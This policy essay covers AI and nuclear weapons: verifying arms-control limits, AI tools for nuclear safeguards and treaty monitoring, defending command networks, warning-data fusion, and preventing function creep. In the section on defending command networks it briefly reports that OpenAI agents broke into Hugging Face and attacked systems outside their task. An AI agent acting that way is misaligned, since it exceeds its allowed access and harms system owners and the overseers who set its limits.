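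Trusted execution environments are protected areas of a chip that can confirm which software is running inside them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that detailed checks of this kind are "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", although the technology is getting closer to making them possible. Even if it works, China's armed forces and the Pentagon are unlikely to trust checks that rely on each other's chips.

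Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that physical inspection can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. This is reasonable for commercial data centres, but states are least willing to allow inspections of nuclear command posts. Fujimoto and Benz propose testing whether limits on computing power would reduce risk more reliably in military AI than in AI generally. Such limits might restrain large planning models, but probably not a small model that classifies missiles.

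Daley argues that better monitoring can also make agreement harder. If a state releases only totals from its logs, a rival with good AI may combine them with satellite images and infer when the state's forces are on alert. The state would then release less, the rival would become more suspicious, and the rival's legislature would demand more access. Daley proposes designing channels that reveal only whether the state is complying and that let the inspected state check what has passed through them. Researchers have tested ways to measure and reduce such leaks on six limited tasks, but not against a hostile government.

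### Three policies

A government could agree only to limits it can verify, accept some promises it can't verify, or pay for research before it negotiates.

Agreeing only to verifiable limits avoids false confidence and is easier to defend in a legislature. The 1963 test ban treaty took this approach. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other states could detect, but not tests underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union carried out hundreds more underground tests. Applied to AI and nuclear weapons, this policy would favour a launcher freeze and perhaps a ban on armed drones near missile bases, but would leave out submarine tracking and the use of language models to advise leaders. Opponents could also keep raising the standard for verification, since someone can always imagine another way to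 cheat.

Unverified pledges can still restrain officials at home and give other governments clear grounds to protest if they are broken. But Su and colleagues warn that without working definitions, technical benchmarks and ways to hold people accountable, a commitment to human control may not be a meaningful safeguard. AI Frontiers argues that there is little need for the pledge, partly because public outcry would stop a democratic government from giving AI control of nuclear decisions. It notes that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". But public opinion restrains a government less when the system is secret, and much less in an authoritarian state.

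A government can decide which pledges to accept by asking whether it would still want to keep its own promise if it learned that its rival had broken the same one. The United States would probably still want to keep humans in control of launch, since automating its own decision would not protect it from a launch ordered by a Russian computer. A state with a single command bunker might decide differently. Most navies would not want to keep a promise not to track submarines if a rival broke it, so that promise needs verification or a very good relationship between the states.

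The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports this test. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, so the Soviet breach gave it little reason to rebuild its own programme.

Su and colleagues suggest banning autonomous systems that deliver nuclear weapons as an early goal. A state that sees little military value in these systems could also accept such a ban. Su and colleagues think it might have to cover every uncrewed vehicle able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise claim that a nuclear system was conventional. Radiation detectors might show that a particular drone had no nuclear warhead on the day of an inspection, but not what it would carry in a war.

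The Group of Scientific Experts is a good precedent for doing research before negotiating limits. This international body developed and tested methods for detecting nuclear explosions, and governments later used its ideas in the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. However, as Daley notes, this took two decades, even within an existing arms control system. AI changes too quickly for negotiators to wait that long, and a government that doesn't want limits can delay them by asking for more studies.

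Support for such research is growing. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI. But tools that monitor large data centres won't necessarily work in a command post, so a funder interested in nuclear risk should pay directly for tools that do.

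The best policy is for states to make pledges that pass the test now and negotiate a launcher freeze that they can check with existing methods, while researchers work on the limits that nobody can yet check. A useful first project would be a mock command post with invented data, in which engineers from rival states try to send a false launch order past a one-way link and a set of seals. If they succeed, both governments will know about the weakness before they sign anything. Britain and Norway did something similar from 2007, when they practised inspecting the dismantlement of a mock warhead. The cost should be modest, since Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

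## Using AI where it lowers nuclear risk

Inspectors can use AI to check uranium stocks, missile silos and nuclear tests, though they may never be able to check much of what AI does in a command post. Armed forces can also use AI to find faults in their own nuclear systems. The evidence for these benefits includes a measured result from 2026 for safeguards inspectors, but most claims about warning and command systems are still expectations.

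### Nuclear safeguards

States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are checks that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out these checks worldwide, and Euratom inspectors also carry them out in the European Union. Cameras record what happens between inspectors' visits. The IAEA maintained more than 1,300 cameras in 2021, and people have to review the footage.

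AI can shorten that review. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, has developed a tool that Euratom is introducing across the EU. According to the centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool can cut the number of events that inspectors have to examine closely in a six-month period from 700 to 11.

*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training models to sort surveillance images into relevant and irrelevant. Objects and activities vary so much between facilities that developers train a separate model for each camera and area of interest. A vision model that already recognises general features of images processes each image, and a small classifier uses its output to sort them. Inspectors label a few images,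 and the software then selects the most useful ones for them to label next and copies their labels to similar images.

A false alarm wastes a few minutes of an inspector's time, but a missed event could let a state remove plutonium unnoticed for months. Seals and material accounts might still reveal the loss. The Joint Research Centre claims that the tool still finds everything that matters, but this is the developer's own assessment, and the 98% figure measures labour saved rather than diversions detected. Inspectors could keep testing the claim by reviewing a random sample of the events the tool discards. If five of the 689 discarded events were relevant, a random sample of 70 would have a 42% chance of including at least one of them.

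Results for other safeguards tools are weaker. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets people search surveillance images by typing a description. Participants in a training exercise received it well, but their reaction doesn't measure its accuracy. *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021) reports that AI for checking spent reactor fuel sometimes matched traditional instruments but was not accurate enough to use on its own.

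Developers also have few real images for training their models. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* describes how Sandia National Laboratories in the United States generated artificial images of containers for uranium hexafluoride, the material that enrichment plants process. However, models trained only on artificial images often do badly on real ones.

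The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, which summarises an expert workshop held in January 2025, concludes that AI can't replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. Leaving these tasks to people makes it harder for a state accused of cheating to blame the software. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has had to deny that an automated system draws the agency's conclusions, according to a meeting summary by Citizen Portal.

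In *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, Alvira (2026) hoped that technical uses like these could lead to limited cooperation among the treaty's parties. The 2026 review conference took no action on AI, so nobody has yet tested the idea.

### Satellite images, trade records and nuclear tests

Treaty monitors can use software that compares new satellite images with older ones and marks changes, such as a new silo, for an analyst to examine. This would help states check compliance with the freeze on strategic launchers that Kimball proposes. But the IAEA's workshop report advises the agency to develop its own benchmarks for satellite imagery to find out how well models perform under inspection conditions. Without such benchmarks, the benefit is largely untested.

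Mistakes in this work usually take a while to do harm, so an analyst who doubts that a marked object is a silo can wait for another image. The danger is greater if a government publicly accuses a rival before checking, because it will be reluctant to withdraw the accusation.

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, report that in 2019 and 2020 researchers applied machine learning to more than 4 million trade records and found 50 new leads on possible illicit nuclear trade. Automating data preparation also helped them identify twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier manual work had. Investigators still have to check each lead, because a lead isn't proof of smuggling.

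Inspectors may need such gains just to keep up with states that use AI to hide nuclear work. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a race between concealment and detection, and several of the 32 experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed fear that AI will help states enrich uranium in secret. The material for one bomb takes far less enrichment work than a year's fuel for a large reactor, so a hidden plant can be much smaller than a commercial one.

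AI might also help to detect very small nuclear tests, which seismic stations can miss. The radioactive products of fission emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, which scientists can use to estimate how much energy an explosion released. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) proposes using machine learning to make this estimate. The instruments would probably have to be close to the experiment, so the method suits states that agree to on-site visits. It could not settle the American accusation that China conducted a nuclear test in June 2020. A wrong result could give a rival an excuse to resume testing, but scientists would have weeks to recheck the data before any government had to respond.

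### Defending NC3 networks

The Federation of American Scientists lists searching for software flaws among the lower-risk uses of AI. Engineers would give a model a copy of the code, and the model would look for possible flaws and write an input to trigger each one. The engineers could then run each input to see whether the program fails. They would repair any confirmed flaws and test the repairs before installing them.

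No government has published results from using AI to find flaws in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, so the evidence comes from civilian systems. Anthropic's Mythos model and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face suggest that AI can find real flaws, and that an enemy could also use it to find them. Defenders have an advantage because they hold the code, which an attacker may have to steal first.

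A false report wastes an engineer's time, while a missed flaw leaves the system no worse unless people stop looking because the model found nothing. A bad repair is more dangerous because it could block a genuine order. The list of unrepaired flaws would also be very valuable to a spy. Engineers should keep the model on an isolated computer with no route to the real network, since OpenAI's agents attacked systems outside their task.

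AI could also monitor a working network for unusual traffic. It should alert a technician rather than cut connections itself, because a false alarm could otherwise leave a missile crew unable to communicate.

Attackers may go after people as well as computers. Shirley Ann Jackson, a physicist whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed, suggests, so far only as an idea, placing false profiles of people such as missile launch officers in commercial databases. If somebody tried to manipulate or blackmail these invented officers, the armed forces would know that real ones were in danger.

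Lin proposes a more conventional use of AI. The United States continuously checks people with nuclear duties for problems such as debt, crime or drug use, and AI could flag records for a human to review. A wrong flag could damage someone's career, so the person flagged should be able to see it and respond.

### Maintenance

Predictive maintenance software learns from sensor readings and repair records which signs come before a breakdown, so technicians can replace a part before it fails. Lin notes that the US Air Force chose an AI programme as its official system for predictive maintenance in 2023. In China, AI robots look for faults at the Hongyanhe nuclear power plant, according to Su and colleagues. Neither source gives a figure for the failures prevented.

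Austin Long, who wrote one of the two background papers for the Federation's roundtable, also thinks AI may help prevent handling errors like those of 2007, when a US bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country. Software could compare each weapon's recorded position with movement orders and alert staff when the two don't match. This benefit is also expected rather than demonstrated.

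### Warning data and simulation

Shaw and colleagues' experts often named more reliable warning of an attack as a benefit of AI, but they gave no error rates. Developers would have to train such software partly on invented attacks, and if they guess wrong about how an enemy would attack, the software will learn the wrong pattern.

Shaw and colleagues suggest combining the votes of several different models. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, adds that developers could train the models on different data. Voting helps most when the models fail for different reasons, but it can also cause a real attack to be missed. If three models each detect 99% of attacks and their errors are independent, a rule that requires all three to agree will detect only 97%. Requiring two votes out of three would detect almost all attacks, but would let through more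 false alarms.

Voting among models would probably not have helped during the false alarm of November 1979. Lin and Wright both attribute the alarm to a training tape, and Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack. A realistic tape contains everything the sensors would report in an attack, so every model would have received the same convincing data. People had to check other sources to discover the mistake.

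This is also a warning about using AI in exercises. Software could generate hundreds of different false alarms for crews to practise on, and could play an opponent who behaves unexpectedly. But a more realistic simulation will also be more convincing if someone loads it into the live system, so training computers should not be connected to operational ones. Instructors should also treat a language model as only one possible opponent, because such models answer inconsistently in simulated crises.

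Su and colleagues note that AI simulations already help the United States check that its warheads are still safe and reliable. These simulations reduce the need for explosive testing, but the same methods can speed up the design of new warheads. Long expects the states with the most test data to gain the most. He thinks China, which has carried out far fewer tests than the United States or Russia, could advance very quickly if it obtained such data or resumed full-scale testing.

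### Four questions for choosing a use

Lin lists six signs that a use of AI is less risky: mistakes have small consequences, companies already do something similar, people have time to review the output, there is a known right answer to compare the output with, the rest of the system works without the AI, and someone can limit the damage if the AI fails. He considers a use more sensible the more of these signs apply. But counting them can mislead, because one very serious danger may outweigh five advantages.

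A government could instead ask four questions in order:

1. What is the worst harm that an error could do? Reviewers should consider false alarms and misses separately, and follow the output to the last person who acts on it.
2. How long would people have to catch the error before someone acts?
3. Can a person check the output without relying on the software or its data?
4. Could a rival reasonably see the use as preparation for an attack?

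The government can start a trial of an AI system at once if the worst harm it could cause is a repair bill. If the worst harm is a mistaken nuclear launch, the government should go ahead only when people have both the time and an independent way to catch the error. Otherwise, it should narrow the system's use until they do, or reject it. If a rival might see the use as a threat, the government can limit who receives the system's output and explain the use publicly.

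The table applies these questions to predictive maintenance of missile equipment and to software that combines warning data into a single verdict on whether an attack is under way.

| Question | Predictive maintenance | Fusion of warning data |
|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | Technicians replace a sound part, or a faulty one stays in service | A leader launches on a false alarm, or learns of an attack too late |
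| Time to catch an error | Usually days or weeks | Minutes |
| Independent check | A technician tests the part | Officers compare the original readings and call the sensor sites, if there is time |
| How a rival may see it | Routine upkeep | Fewer false alarms, or preparation to launch on warning |
| Decision | Start, and keep the normal inspections | Reject the single verdict and allow narrower uses |

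Both tools find patterns in sensor data, and the warning software might be more accurate. Their risks differ because a technician can check a maintenance alert by testing the pump, while officers facing a possible attack may not have time to check a warning.

Some narrower uses of the warning software would pass. It could look for faulty sensors in peacetime, when engineers have time to confirm each fault. It could also run alongside the existing system for a year or two without showing crews its output, so that testers could compare the two systems' errors. But adding intelligence on an enemy's nuclear readiness, as Long suggests, would make the software harder to approve, because it would then be judging intent, and engineers can't test those judgments the way they can test a missile classifier.

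If maintenance software wrongly reported that dozens of missiles were about to fail, commanders might think they were losing their deterrent. Technicians should therefore confirm such a forecast before it goes beyond the maintenance unit.

### When monitoring also helps targeting

The fourth question is hardest to answer for satellite monitoring. In 2013, North Korea released a propaganda video showing the inside of a plant for assembling missile launchers. Shaw and colleagues recount how Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute and his team built a computer model of the building from details such as its unusual windows, then used satellite images, defectors' accounts and other public sources to find two buildings that matched. The team used little automation, but Shaw and colleagues expect AI to take over parts of such searches. An inspector could use the result to monitor missile production,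 and an air force could use it to choose a target.

Su and colleagues describe a Chinese radar satellite that took images of a US naval base in Norfolk, Virginia. The satellite is believed to carry AI processors for identifying targets quickly. Images like these can help to count the ships in port or to attack them.

A treaty monitor needs to know how many mobile launchers a state has and can wait weeks for the answer, while an attacker needs to know within minutes where each one is. States that build a shared monitoring system could therefore release only totals for large regions, after a delay. This would not protect factories and silos, which don't move, but rivals usually already know where the silos are.

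One of Shaw and colleagues' experts proposes fixing wireless tags to nuclear weapons. The tags, combined with zero-knowledge proofs, could show that the declared number of weapons was inside a declared area without revealing their exact locations. Nobody has shown that this would work for a whole arsenal, and a state might fear that an enemy could track the tags' signals.

None of these limits would stop a state from using its own satellites for targeting. A shared system would add little for the United States and China, which can track launchers without one. A state with few satellites might gain more, which is another reason the system should not release precise or recent positions.

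### How function creep happens

Suppose an air force approves software that predicts failures in missile equipment so that staff can order spare parts. The forecasts prove accurate, so staff also begin using them to report how many missiles will be ready next week. Planners then link these figures to the software that assigns missiles to targets. In a crisis, the president's briefing includes a forecast from the software that 15% of the missiles will be out of service within three days. This could push the president towards using the missiles early.

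Nobody in this example was obviously reckless, and the model itself may not have changed. Each group of users found it cheaper to adopt an existing tool than to commission a new one, and the tool's good record with spare parts seemed to justify trusting it. But different people came to rely on the output, for different decisions and with different amounts of time to check it. A review that looks only at software updates would miss these changes.

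The Federation of American Scientists proposes "firebreaks", which would require a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before a support tool moves into a more sensitive role. In the example, all three steps should come before the first readiness report. Reviewers would ask the four questions again, since commanders would now be relying on the forecasts. Testers would measure how well the software predicts the readiness of the whole force, which its record with individual parts doesn't show. The official responsible for nuclear planning would then decide whether to authorise the new role, because the maintenance chief has no authority over war plans.

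To make such changes visible, the original approval should list who may receive the output and which decisions they may base on it. Adding a recipient, decision or data source, or reducing the time for checks, would then require a new approval. Engineers can block links to systems that aren't on the list. Approvals could also expire after two years, so that officials have to review how people actually use the tool.

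An officer can get around these barriers without touching the software by typing a forecast into a briefing. Under a disclosure rule like the one Shanahan proposes, the president would at least know where the forecast came from. Commanders may also ask for exceptions during a war. The rules could allow an exception for a few days, but it should then end automatically, and legislators should be told about it.

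### What caution costs

People who want faster adoption argue that caution is also dangerous. Existing warning systems have produced false alarms, old equipment fails, and hackers can exploit undiscovered flaws. Higgins thinks AI could give leaders more time by presenting relevant information faster. If these benefits are real, delay leaves in place risks that governments could have reduced.

Critics worry that every safe use of AI makes a dangerous one more likely, because once a force has bought the software, connected the data and trained its crews, extending the tool to new tasks is easier than justifying a limit. Even Lin's advice could add to this worry. He recommends low-stakes uses partly so that armed forces can gain experience before attempting riskier ones.

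Analysts at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency needed image software because they had too many images to examine, and its output is already used in nuclear targeting. Long says the software has not produced risky results so far, and that it may help to prevent mistakes like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A tool can therefore move closer to nuclear targeting without causing an accident, but a government that approves AI for sorting images should still expect that move.

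How far critics are right depends largely on what evidence officials accept. Correct forecasts about pumps, however many, don't show how a model would classify an unfamiliar missile track. Experience with maintenance will add little pressure to automate warning if officials require separate evidence for each use, but strong pressure if they treat AI as one technology that has earned their trust.

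The two arguments also apply to different tools. Delaying the Euratom camera software would give up a measured saving, even though nobody in a launch centre uses it. Nobody has publicly measured the benefit of using AI to combine warning data, and an error there could do the most harm. A ban on all AI connected with nuclear matters would treat both tools the same way. It would be better to expand safeguards tools now, search isolated copies of software for flaws, and put barriers against function creep in place before the first maintenance tool enters service. For warning data, a silent trial would give governments the error rates they need to judge what they lose by waiting.
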